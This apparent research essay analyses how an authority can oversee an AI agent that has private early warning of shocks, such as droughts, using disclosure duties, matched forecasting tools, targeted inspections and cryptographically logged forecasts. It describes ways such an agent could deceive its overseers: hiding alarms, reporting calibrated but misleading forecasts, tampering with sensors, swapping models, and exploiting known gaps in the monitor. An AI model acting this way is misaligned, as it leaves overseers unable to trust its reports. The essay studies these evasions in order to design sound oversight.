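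An 1817 Supreme Court case closely resembles that of an agent with early warning of a shock. In 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Organ learned before the public did that the United States and Britain had made peace, and he quickly bought a large quantity of tobacco. The peace ended a naval blockade, and the price rose by 30 to 50 percent. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a buyer had no duty to volunteer such news, though neither side could mislead the other.

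The main reply is that private profit is a poor guide to what information is worth to society. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished discovery from foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will learn in time. Someone with foreknowledge can make a fortune by trading with people who lack it, even if the information leads to no extra production. Organ's purchase moved money from the seller to him and did little to get tobacco to anyone sooner. Rewarding this advantage encourages people to spend real resources competing over who bears a loss.

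In the reservoir example, the southern agent lost about four times what the northern agent gained from its private alarm, even before counting the cost of the sensors. If the northern agent uses its forecast only to overdraw, a disclosure rule that discourages it from forecasting does no harm.

Most forecasts also have better uses, and for these Kronman's argument is still somewhat persuasive. Northern farmers could use the same alarm to plant a hardier crop, or both districts could use it to ration water in time. But the farmers would gain from planting the hardier crop even if the south had the forecast too, so the north would still have some reason to produce it. AI has also made some forecasting cheap, as the small budget behind the Metaculus Cup winner suggests. When forecasting is expensive, as with a large network of soil sensors, the authority could pay for the forecasts it receives.

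A narrower duty would answer most of the objection. The agent could keep a forecast private for decisions that affect only its own district. It would have to tell the authority about the forecast before using it to change how much it drew from the reservoir, or before making a commitment that depended on the reservoir. In a cartel, the agent should report to the regulator and not to the other firms, which could use shared forecasts to keep prices high.

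An agent could try to escape even this duty by pumping more whenever its data resembled the run-up to past droughts, without producing an explicit forecast that it would have to hand over. The phrase "ought to have known" in the notice rules is useful against this, because it would make the agent answerable for what it should have inferred from its data, whether or not it estimated the risk.

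## Giving the monitor the agent's forecasting tools

A duty to disclose depends on the agent's honesty. The river authority would rely less on that honesty if it forecast droughts itself with the tools the agent uses, which include an AI model, its input data and a computing budget for each forecast. The authority also needs time to act on the result. Each of these removes a different part of the agent's forecasting advantage, so an authority that buys only the model may gain little.

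### The model and the computing budget

With the agent's model, the authority could draw equally good conclusions from the facts they both have. A general model such as ChatGPT or Claude may not be enough, because specialised forecasting systems usually put a general model inside a scaffold, a program that takes it through a long research process. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model turns their reasoning into a final forecast.

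*AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in general models. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat the equivalent bots without them by 5 to 11 points a question, on a scale that compares each bot with the other entrants. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the advantage equaled roughly six to twelve months of progress. In July 2026, several people in the field said nine months was too low when speaking to Astral Codex Ten, whose later estimate is about six months.

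A model that trails by nine months makes somewhat less accurate forecasts, but that doesn't mean it warns of a drought nine months later. Nobody seems to have measured how many days of warning are lost because of the lower accuracy.

The authority may not need the agent's model. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match a stronger one. They sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping comparisons and used earlier questions to set the weight of each forecaster in a pair. In 11 of the 16, some pair of weaker forecasters did at least as well as the best single forecaster, and in all 16 some pair came within 5 percent of its Brier score. With about 70 pairs per comparison, a few would do well by luck, and an authority would have to choose its pair in advance. Still, the result suggests that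 an authority with a modest budget could come close to the agent's accuracy.

The monitor could also buy a specialised forecasting system. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, but the start-up Mantic has also worked for the British government. Cartel members could buy one too, and use it to police each other and keep prices high.

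The amount of computing a model uses also affects its forecasts. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points a question at high effort and 4.56 at standard effort. An authority that licensed the agent's model but ran it at standard effort could therefore still forecast much worse than an agent running at high effort.

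The better setting is affordable for droughts. One forecast from FutureSearch's system took five minutes and cost Astral Codex Ten $8, so daily forecasts would cost about $2,900 a year. In a market that set a new power price every five minutes, a forecast for each price would cost about $840,000 a year in total, and each forecast would arrive just as the next price was set.

### Data and time to act

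Some of the agent's data are for sale. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises a Metaculus survey of 39 bot makers, in which bots that used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). No single search service was consistently better than the others. The authority can subscribe to several services and to the specialist datasets that companies such as Mantic use.

Even with the agent's forecasting model, the monitor can't get the soil sensor readings from the northern farms or the northern district's plans. If the north intends to plant a thirstier crop, only its agent has the information to predict how much harm a dry June would do. And if the agent's warning depends on the sensor readings, an identical model without them won't produce that warning.

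The districts could make access to the sensors a condition of the quota. The authority would then rely on readings that the agent might alter, so it would need a few sensors of its own as a check. The agent might also misreport its forecast if asked for it.

Even if the authority got the same forecast on the same day as the agent, it would still need three weeks to prepare. It could shorten the delay by keeping temporary meters near the pumps.

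### Using an earlier warning

In early May, the authority could announce that June's quota will be six units instead of ten, and that anything a district overdraws in May will be subtracted from its June quota. The northern agent would then have a reason not to overdraw in May.

Limiting storage would reduce the gain from cheating, because extra water in May is worth little to the north if it can't keep the water until June. But the same limit would stop an honest agent from filling its tanks within its quota, which is often the most sensible way to prepare.

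The authority could also move its inspections to the weeks before the drought, when the water level is still fairly easy to interpret. Unlike a new quota, an inspection doesn't need to reveal the coming drought to the southern agent, and knowing about the drought might change how that agent behaves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* includes the question of what to reveal to which agents among the research the foundation wants to fund.

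### Where to send ten inspectors

Suppose the authority can afford ten inspections in every 100 months, and an inspection always detects an overdraw. If the agent gains G by overdrawing and faces a fine F with probability p, the fine deters it when

p × F > G

The gain is 2, as in the earlier worked example. For now, ignore the future cooperation that the agent would lose.

The agent gets ten alarms in those 100 months and overdraws only after an alarm. If the authority picks its ten months at random, it has a 10 percent chance of inspecting in any alarm month, so the fine must exceed 20. If it sees the same ten alarms and inspects after each one, a fine above 2 is enough. It could also keep the fine just above 20 and inspect after one alarm in ten, which would deter the agent equally well with a tenth of the inspections.

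Counting lost cooperation reduces the two fines only slightly. An agent that inspectors catch after an alarm also loses future cooperation worth 1.03, so each fine can be lower by that amount.

Suppose the authority's system picks up seven of the ten alarms and raises no others. The authority inspects in those seven months and spreads its other three inspections at random over the remaining 93 months.

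| What the authority sees | What the agent knows | Chance of inspection when it overdraws | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | – | 10% | Above 20 |
| All ten alarms | – | 100% | Above 2 |
| Seven of ten | Not which three the authority missed | 71% | Above 2.8 |
| Seven of ten | Which three the authority missed | 3.2% | Above 62 |

In the last case, the agent overdraws only after the three alarms that the authority missed, and the authority would have done better to inspect at random. An agent that had the authority's model could identify those alarms by running it on public data alone, which is a drawback of buying exactly what the agent uses. The authority can limit the damage by keeping its settings and some of its data secret, and by reserving more inspections for random months.

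Breaches also have to be deterred in months without an alarm. If all ten inspections follow alarms, the fine deters no breaches in the other 90 months. The agent has more cooperation to lose in those months, and with the earlier payoffs it keeps to its quota as long as the chance of tracing a breach is at least 36 percent. When the inflow is normal, the water level alone may make breaches that traceable. If it doesn't, the authority has to reserve some inspections for months without an alarm.

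### The cost of false alarms

Of the ten alarms in an average 100 months, nearly two (18 percent) are false, meaning no shock follows. If the authority cuts quotas or limits storage after every alarm, honest districts will sometimes lose water or leave fields unplanted for nothing.

A restriction is worthwhile on average if it costs the districts less each time than 82% of what it saves them if a drought follows. It easily meets that condition if it costs half of what it would save in a drought, but not if it costs nine-tenths.

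When shocks are rarer, a much larger share of alarms are false. The agent's alarm catches 82 percent of shocks and sounds in 2 percent of months with no shock coming. If shocks came in one month out of 100, instead of one in ten, an alarm with the same rates would catch about eight shocks in 1,000 months and give about 20 false warnings. About 71 percent of its alarms would be false, so restricting the agent after every alarm would be worthwhile only if each restriction that preceded a real shock prevented more than three times the loss that a restriction causes.

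The authority can estimate its false-alarm rate before it restricts anyone. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting start-ups give their systems snapshots of old data and re-run past questions. The authority could do the same with its river records. But if a model's training data included the droughts in those records, it will appear to forecast better than it does, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't solve this.

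When a warning is doubtful, an inspection does less harm than a restriction on storage, because an honest agent loses little when an inspector visits. The inspection is useful even if the alarm turns out to be false, since an agent that saw the same alarm was as tempted to overdraw as if it had been true. The monitor could reasonably inspect when it forecasts a 30 percent chance of a shock and restrict storage only when the chance is much higher.

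### When both sides make the same mistakes

If the authority uses a similar model to the agent's, the two will often make the same mistakes. Even models from different companies make correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions, and found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. This measure exaggerates the similarity, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if the small differences between their forecasts were random. The models in the study are also old by now.

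Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a more careful measure on 38 models and ten sets of test questions. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, then corrected for how often each model was wrong and how often other models chose each wrong answer. A score of zero means the models agreed no more than chance would predict, and one is the maximum. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space was saved by compressing their answers together. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the error score and the least similar averaged 0.086, so choosing a less similar model roughly halved the shared errors but didn't remove them.

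Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models with the same developer or underlying architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, though this figure doesn't account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

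An authority gains less from averaging several forecasts when the forecasts are similar. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose two models put the chance of a drought at 90 and 70 percent, and the drought comes. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. Their average forecast of 80 percent has a squared error of 0.04, and the improvement of 0.01 comes entirely from the difference between their forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and averaging their forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047 because the forecasts differed so little.

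Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were similar to each other, lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers, who work at Mantic, give no margins of error, so the ranking of these losses is more reliable than their sizes.

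An authority that wants the most accurate drought forecast should combine different models. But it should copy the agent's model as closely as it can, including its mistakes, if it wants to predict when the agent will be tempted to exploit a forecast. If the agent's model and the copy both miss a drought, the farms suffer, but the agent has no forecast of that drought to exploit.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the monitor judges the agent's conduct, for example when the authority asks a copy of the agent's model whether the pumping in May looked like honest preparation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that AI monitors judge the same action differently when the context implies that they took it themselves. It also reviews research in which models favoured their own outputs and those of similar systems. None of this work concerned reservoirs, but it is a good reason to use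 a copy of the agent's model to forecast the weather and another developer's model to judge the agent. Because models from different developers share errors too, an official should still check the most important cases.

### Can the agent always stay ahead?

One might object that upgrading the monitor won't let it catch up with the agent, because whenever the authority buys a better system, the northern district can buy an even better one.

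The authority can have a shorter lead time than the agent, though, as long as it has enough warning to respond before the agent has good reason to act. The agent gains little by acting very early. With the payoffs from the worked example, suppose the agent is certain that a drought will end the agreement and that the others will trace any overdraw at once. Overdrawing gains it 2, but it then loses 2 in every month that remains before the drought. If it overdraws in the last month before the drought, it loses nothing. If it overdraws one month earlier, it loses 1.6 after discounting to the month of the overdraw. Two months earlier, the loss is 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88, which is more than the gain. The agent therefore does best by waiting for the last month, however long it has known about the drought.

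The authority therefore needs its meters in place when that last month begins. Installing them takes three weeks, so it needs about seven weeks' warning. The agent currently has eight. If the authority gets eight weeks as well, a later upgrade that gives the agent sixteen makes little difference.

This reply is weaker if the authority doesn't trace early overdraws, because the agent could then fill its tanks over several months. It also depends on the authority seeing every drought the agent sees. If an upgrade let only the agent foresee additional droughts, the problem of the three missed alarms would return, and seven weeks' notice of all the other droughts wouldn't prevent it. New private sensors are more likely to give the agent this advantage than a newer model, since the authority can buy the model too.

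Fast shocks are harder still. If an agent can foresee a spike in power prices ten minutes ahead, no forecasting tool will give an official time to intervene. The market operator would need a limit that takes effect automatically.

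## Giving every agent the same forecast

An authority with a good drought forecast can keep it private and use it to decide when to inspect, or publish it as a common forecast, which all the agents and the monitor see at the same time. Publishing removes the northern agent's advantage over both the authority and the southern district. It also means two agents, instead of one, know when cheating would benefit them most.

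The earlier worked example, in which a shock follows 82 percent of alarms and ends the agreement, gives an idea of how much the agents lose when both get the same forecast. After a public alarm, neither agent expects enough future cooperation to make keeping its quota worthwhile, so both overdraw and each gets 1 that month instead of 3. The table shows how much better off each agent is with the agreement than if neither ever kept its quota.

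| Who sees the alarm | Northern agent | Southern agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.14 | 7.14 | 14.3 |
| The northern agent | 7.47 | 5.77 | 13.2 |
| Both agents, and nobody can fine them | 6.11 | 6.11 | 12.2 |
| The northern agent and an authority that can fine it | 7.14 | 7.14 | 14.3 |

Publishing the alarm helps the southern agent a little but hurts the northern agent much more. If the districts agreed to overlook any overdrawing after a false alarm, each would get 6.43, which is still less than if nobody had an alarm. An authority that could reliably fine both agents could publish the alarm without this loss. Publishing is therefore riskiest when the authority can see a drought coming but can't do much about breaches.

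### Forecasting the most tempting month

Most research on common forecasts concerns cartels. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms know the current level of demand exactly. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) examines what happens as sellers' forecasts of demand improve. Better forecasts help a cartel match its prices to demand, which raises its profit. But they also make each seller more tempted to undercut the others when it expects high demand.

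In a simple example, two sellers equally split a market worth 10 in a strong month and 2 in a weak one, and strong and weak months are equally likely. If one seller undercuts the other, it takes the whole market for a month, and after that neither earns anything. The discount factor is 0.6. Without a forecast, each seller expects to earn 3 a month. Undercutting would gain a seller an expected 3 that month but lose it future profits worth 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 4.5, so both sellers keep to the agreed price.

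With a perfect forecast, a seller can wait for a strong month and gain 5 by undercutting, which is more than the 4.5 it would lose in future profits. To prevent this, the cartel has to lower its price in strong months. But a lower price also reduces the future profits that deter undercutting, so the price has to fall further, until each seller earns only 3 in a strong month. Each then earns an average of 2 a month, compared with 3 when neither had a forecast. The cartel can't sustain the original price once forecasts of a strong month are right more than 87.5 percent of the time.

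These sellers would avoid this problem if they were more patient, with a discount factor of at least 0.625. Below 0.5, they couldn't collude even without a forecast. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2024) likewise finds that accurate forecasts undermine monopoly prices when sellers are moderately patient. The example leaves out the benefit of matching prices to demand, so it may make forecasts look worse for the cartel than they are.

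At the reservoir, the equivalent of the price cut is a looser quota in May, under which the districts keep some, but not all, of the benefit of restraint.

### Knowing less about the future

Miklós-Thal and Tucker's sellers forecast demand in the current period, whereas a drought forecast made in April is about June. Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studies forecasts of later periods. In a Markov game, players face a series of different games, and the chances of each possible next game depend on the current one. Before acting, the players see a public signal about future games. One signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

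Kloosterman's main result concerns strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all players follow the same strategy after every possible history, so they never single out one player for punishment. If the payoffs satisfy a curvature condition, then at any given level of patience, any payoff that players can reach in such an equilibrium with more informative signals is also possible with less informative ones. Better public information about the future therefore can't improve the best outcome and may make it unattainable. A stricter version of the condition extends the result to all subgame perfect equilibria, meaning those that rely only on threats the players would carry out.

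To see why curvature matters, suppose two agents can hold back by any amount, each unit of restraint is equally valuable, and the gain from cheating is the square of the restraint. Future cooperation is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. If neither agent knows which, each expects to lose 50 by cheating, so both can hold back by about 7.1 units without either wanting to cheat. If both know, they can hold back by ten units when cooperation is worth 100 and not at all when it is worth nothing, for an average of five.

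A shared forecast can increase or reduce cooperation when agents must cooperate fully or not at all. In the game that Chalioti and Hunmna used, players without a forecast could cooperate in the opening round as long as the chance of poorer payoffs later was no more than 65 percent. At a 50 percent chance, they could always cooperate in that round without a forecast, but with a perfect public forecast they could do so only in the half of games where the forecast was good. At an 80 percent chance, they couldn't cooperate without a forecast, but with one they could in the fifth of games where it was good.

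Kloosterman's curvature condition has to exclude cases like the last one. When the condition fails, Kloosterman finds that less informative signals can still allow higher payoffs, but only at some levels of patience. A public forecast is most dangerous to the districts if they would otherwise have cooperated based on average prospects. If droughts are so common that neither district trusts the agreement, a forecast of several wet months might persuade them to start cooperating.

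### When nobody can see who cheated

The sellers in Miklós-Thal and Tucker's model see one another's prices, but the districts can't see each other's pumps. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Martin and Rasch, 2022), which has the same main title as Miklós-Thal and Tucker's paper, covers the case of hidden actions. It appeared in a journal two years later as *Demand forecasting, signal precision, and collusion with hidden actions*, but the figures below come from the 2022 version.

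In each period, the market has either its full set of customers or none, with equal probability. Two firms get the same forecast, which is right with probability ρ, its precision. Customers will pay up to v. A share λ of them are flexible and buy from the cheapest firm they know about, while the rest are loyal and divide equally between the firms. A firm can spend F on promotion to advertise a slightly lower price and win all the flexible customers. Promotion doesn't attract new customers, so the cartel does best if both firms charge v and neither promotes.

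Martin and Rasch's example uses v = 1, λ = 1/2 and F = 1/5. After a forecast of customers, a firm that keeps the agreement expects to earn ρ/2, where ρ is the forecast's precision. If it promotes a slightly lower price, it serves three-quarters of the market and expects about 3ρ/4 − 1/5. Its gain from cheating is therefore ρ/4 − 1/5, which is positive only if ρ is above 0.8. The gain grows with precision, which Martin and Rasch call the poaching effect.

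A firm that sells nothing after a good forecast can't tell whether there were no customers or the other firm took them. The firms then start a temporary price war, much as in Green and Porter's model. If both are honest, this happens only when a good forecast turns out to be wrong, which occurs in a share (1 − ρ)/2 of cooperative periods. Better forecasts make these undeserved price wars rarer, which Martin and Rasch call the monitoring effect.

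The price war has to cost each firm just enough to make cheating pointless. Cheating makes a price war more likely only if there are customers, since otherwise the war would start anyway. The price war must therefore cost the gain from cheating divided by ρ. Multiplying this by the chance of an undeserved price war gives the average profit that each firm loses per period:

(1 − ρ)/2 × (ρ/4 − 1/5)/ρ

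If the firms could see each other's actions and were patient enough, each would average 0.25. Subtracting the loss gives:

| Precision of the forecast | Gain from cheating after a good forecast | Chance of an undeserved price war | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 10% | 0.2500 |
| 0.85 | 0.013 | 7.5% | 0.2489 |
| 0.894 | 0.024 | 5.3% | 0.2486 |
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 2.5% | 0.2490 |
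| 1 | 0.050 | 0% | 0.2500 |

Profit is U-shaped in forecast precision. At a precision of 0.80, price wars are common, but the firms don't need costly punishments because cheating gains nothing. Cheating is most tempting at a precision of 1, but no honest firm ever suffers a price war there. The dip between these points is only 0.6 percent of profit. Under Martin and Rasch's assumptions about the cost of promotion, it can't exceed about 9 percent for any values of v, λ and F.

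The forecast can matter more when it determines whether the firms can cooperate at all. If they could see each other's actions, they would need a discount factor of at least two-thirds, however good the forecast was. With hidden actions, they need a discount factor of about 0.77 to sustain cooperation across the whole range of precision from 0.80 upwards. Firms with a discount factor of 0.73 can cooperate only once the precision reaches 0.87, where their average profit jumps from 0.241 to 0.249.

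One step in the 2022 version looks doubtful. Martin and Rasch say that a firm sells nothing when its rival cheats, but its loyal customers should still buy from it. A firm that sold half its usual amount could then be sure that its rival had cheated, because it would have sold nothing if the market had been empty. The basic trade-off doesn't depend on this step, though. O'Connor and Wilson (2019), in *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion*, find a similar trade-off in a model where a firm does lose every customer when its rival undercuts it.

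In O'Connor and Wilson's model, two independent events can each reduce demand, and nobody buys anything if both happen. AI lets both firms predict one of the events but not the other. If they know the predictable event won't happen, a firm with no sales knows its rival cheated and can retaliate permanently. However, both firms also know demand is likely to be high, which is when cheating is most profitable.

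The net effect is ambiguous. O'Connor and Wilson calculated the outcome for 3.9 million combinations of parameter values in a market with linear demand. Collusion was possible only without AI when the predictable event was much more likely than the other, but when it was much less likely, AI sometimes made collusion possible where it otherwise wasn't. On average, AI raised the value of each firm's profits by about 6 percent and lowered customers' benefit by about 4 percent. These averages weight every combination equally, however unrealistic, so they aren't estimates for actual markets.

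O'Connor and Wilson first assumed that the cartel always charged the most profitable price for the demand it expected. When they also let it choose lower prices, AI no longer made collusion impossible anywhere that it had been possible before. A public forecast may therefore break only rigid agreements. This is another reason for the districts to settle in advance how their quotas will change when the forecast does.

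### How a forecast can destroy insurance

Even honest people can lose from a public forecast. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that early public information can prevent people from sharing a risk. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

Suppose a storm hits one of two farms every year, with equal probability. The farm it misses harvests 100 units and the other harvests 20. The farmers insure each other by agreeing that whoever escapes the storm will give the other 40 units, so each ends up with 60. Suppose also that a farmer's wellbeing is the square root of what he ends up with, so an extra unit matters more after a bad harvest. Without the agreement, each farmer's expected wellbeing would be the same as if he were guaranteed 52.4 units, so the insurance is worth about 7.6 units a year to each of them.

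Now suppose that before the farmers make their agreement, a public forecast reveals which farm the storm will hit. The farmer whose crop is safe has no reason to sign, and the other has nothing to offer him. The two farms still produce a total of 120 units, but before the forecast came out, both farmers would have preferred that nobody publish it.

The forecast does no harm if the farmers have already signed a contract that a court will enforce. If they rely on trust, the lucky farmer can back out as soon as he sees the forecast, and only the prospect of needing help in later years might stop him. A warning may also let the other farmer harvest early. If this saves a little over ten units, both farmers are better off on average with the forecast than with the insurance.

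The districts would face the same problem if they had agreed that the one with more rain would give water to the other. They should therefore make that agreement binding before the season's first forecast. The problem would not arise with a drought that hit both equally, because neither district could have insured the other against it.

The closest evidence from a real shared resource comes from the world's largest fishery. In *The value of information in a congested fishery*, Englander, Karp and Simon model boats that get public and private signals about where the fish are densest and may crowd one another. They estimate that more precise private information would raise welfare, while more precise public information would make almost no difference. In a World Bank version of the paper, Englander and colleagues warn that publishing catches in near real time could lower fishers' profits. The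 study is about the value of common information rather than defection, since boats that crowd together aren't breaking an agreement.

### What to publish, and when

A forecaster can also publish only part of what it knows. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) works out what an intermediary should reveal to maximise a cartel's profits. In the paper's main model, the intermediary reports weak demand exactly, so that the firms can adjust their prices. When demand is strong, it reports only that demand is above a certain level, so that the firms can't tell when cheating would be most profitable.

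Real cartels have withheld information for this reason. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative, a group of construction firms that rigged bids for public contracts. Before the largest project, the cooperative's director said he would collect the detailed plans from the firms the town had invited to bid. Members understood that this would make it harder for other firms to estimate their costs, and therefore to defect. *Tacit collusion and voluntary disclosure*, by Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues, presents a model and applies it to US carmakers' production forecasts. In the model, colluding firms likewise disclose information when demand is low and cheating would gain them little.

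Customers pay more under this selective disclosure than they would if the intermediary published everything, so a regulator that wants to weaken a cartel has reason to insist on full publication. At the reservoir, where cooperation is worth protecting, the authority could disclose information selectively, as the cartel's intermediary does.

With the payoffs from the worked example, both agents keep to their quotas as long as the chance of a shock is below 65 percent. In 1,000 months, the authority gets 100 alarms, and shocks follow 82 of them. If it also issues the same warning in 30 other months chosen at random, the chance of a shock after a warning falls to about 64 percent. Neither agent then gains by overdrawing. Farmers still hear about all 82 shocks, but they also get 30 extra warnings, nearly all false. The method fails if the northern agent has its own alarm, since it could tell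 which warnings were added.

The authority can also publish some information after the event. In Martin and Rasch's model, a better forecast makes wrongful punishment rarer but cheating more tempting. If the firms learned only afterwards whether there had been any customers, they could avoid wrongful price wars without knowing in advance when to cheat. The authority could measure the inflow and publish the figure at the end of each month, so that each district could work out what the other had drawn. Farmers would still need drought warnings early enough to change what they plant.

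The cartel models have no outside monitor. Their firms can punish one another only by ending or suspending cooperation, so a forecast that cooperation will soon end anyway leaves them little to threaten each other with. The river authority, by contrast, may still be able to collect a fine after the drought.

These models also give every player the same signal, so they describe what happens once the forecasting advantage has gone, not how much harm the advantage does. Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar, in *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, study private signals and find that as these signals improve, collusion first becomes easier to sustain and then harder. But those signals are about individual customers' tastes, not a shock that affects everyone. O'Connor and Wilson briefly consider a firm that has AI when its rival does not. They suggest that this firm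 may profit by breaking the agreement, and that both firms might therefore adopt AI even if this destroyed their cooperation.

Publishing the authority's forecast removes the northern agent's advantage only if that agent can't make a better forecast. Suppose it can tell from its soil sensors which public alarms are false. After a false alarm, the southern agent overdraws because it expects the agreement to end, while the northern agent knows the agreement could have survived. When the authority misses a drought, the northern agent is again the only one that knows it is coming.

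## Scoring an agent's recorded forecasts after the event

The authority can require the northern agent to hand over its forecasts, but in April nobody can tell whether a reported 10 percent is the agent's real estimate. By July the authority knows what the river did, and it can compare that with the agent's forecasts if it has a log of them that the agent can't rewrite.

### Keeping the log

Suppose that every Monday the agent must state the chance that the river will deliver less than 15 units in each of the next three months. The authority picks the questions, because an agent that picked its own could build a good record by forecasting only easy months and skipping June. The agent forecasts June in April and again in May, so the authority can also check the log to see how early the agent warned it.

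The agent has to answer every question, and a missing answer gets the worst possible score. Otherwise it could skip difficult months, much as some American air-quality monitors seemed to skip polluted days.

The simplest way for an agent to establish when it made a forecast is to send it to the authority immediately. If the forecast is commercially valuable, the agent can instead send a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast and a long random number. The authority can't work out the forecast from the code. When the agent reveals the forecast and the random number in July, the authority recomputes the code to confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. Without the random number, anyone with the code could find the forecast by computing the code for each of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100.

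Nobody can act on a sealed forecast, so the agent loses little in May by recording an alarm, but the authority learns of the drought too late to prepare. In the reservoir case, the authority should probably read the forecasts as they arrive and keep them from the southern district until the month is over, since a public alarm could lead both districts to overdraw.

The authority can score the forecasts if it uses its own river gauge. It shouldn't rely on the northern sensors, because an agent that could alter the readings could make its forecasts look right. It also shouldn't treat one bad score as evidence of cheating, since no shock follows 18 percent of honest alarms. Payments can follow each forecast, but penalties such as losing the right to store water should depend on a longer record.

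The district could still use a weaker model to answer the questions while a better one ran the pumps. To prevent this, each log entry should record the model's version and the data it used. The authority could then rerun the forecast and check that the same model controls the pumping.

### A calibrated record can hide an alarm

An agent that reports 10 percent every Monday, with or without an alarm, will pass a simple calibration check however long the authority waits. The authority could check calibration separately for each season, or for months that follow a dry month. If droughts are more common in August than in April, a constant 10 percent will fail. But these checks use only patterns the authority already knows, and the agent can pass them by adjusting its reports for the season while still hiding what its sensors show.

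A second forecaster helps much more. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a cross-calibration test, which groups the occasions by what both forecasters said and checks each forecaster within each group. Suppose the authority has a benchmark, a forecasting model of its own with the same alarm as the agent. Over 1,000 months, the expected results are:

| Benchmark's forecast | Agent's report | Months | Shocks the agent's report implies | Shocks that occur |
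|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| 2% | 10% | 900 | 90 | 18 |
| All months | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The agent's errors cancel out over the whole record, so the ordinary check misses them. Within each group, they are obvious.

However, the test can't reveal that an agent is hiding alarms if the benchmark misses them too. The authority's system in the inspection example detects seven of every ten alarms. When it detects none, the chance of a shock is about 4.6 percent. An agent that knows what the system can detect could report 82 percent after those seven alarms and 4.6 percent the rest of the time. Its reports would match the benchmark's exactly and pass the test, even though it hid three alarms in ten.

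### Faking knowledge and faking ignorance

Most of the theory on testing forecasters is about a different fraud, in which someone who knows nothing about the weather poses as an expert. The results are surprisingly bad for the tester. For example, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews their 1998 result that a forecaster who knows nothing can be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

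The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. If the forecaster knew the odds Nature was using, it could state those odds each day and be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, guarantees that a single strategy works even if the forecaster doesn't know the odds. The forecaster has to randomise, because Nature could defeat a predictable forecaster by sending rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50 percent and sunshine otherwise.

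Stricter tests don't solve the problem. Alvaro Sandroni studied tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of periods and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost always pass. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, for each such test an ignorant forecaster has a strategy that passes just as reliably. Keeping the test secret doesn't help either, since the forecaster can treat it as a random draw from the possible tests.

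Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that may take forever to pass a forecaster but must fail a bad one in finite time. Their result covers only tests based solely on the forecasts actually made. An authority that can rerun a software agent on invented data could use a test outside that result, by also checking what the agent would have forecast if the weather had been different.

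Under these theorems, a fraudulent strategy exists, but it may not be practical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is so slow that much of cryptography relies on its difficulty. Stewart shows that a tester with prior beliefs about how the data arise can generally test forecasters effectively, if the tester accepts a small risk, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. A river authority with forty years of records has such beliefs.

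Comparing forecasters changes the result if one of them is informed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can tell an informed expert from an uninformed one. The test can be read as a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities the forecasters gave to what happened. But Olszewski and Sandroni found that when none of the forecasters knows the truth, each can invent forecasts that pass a comparative test.

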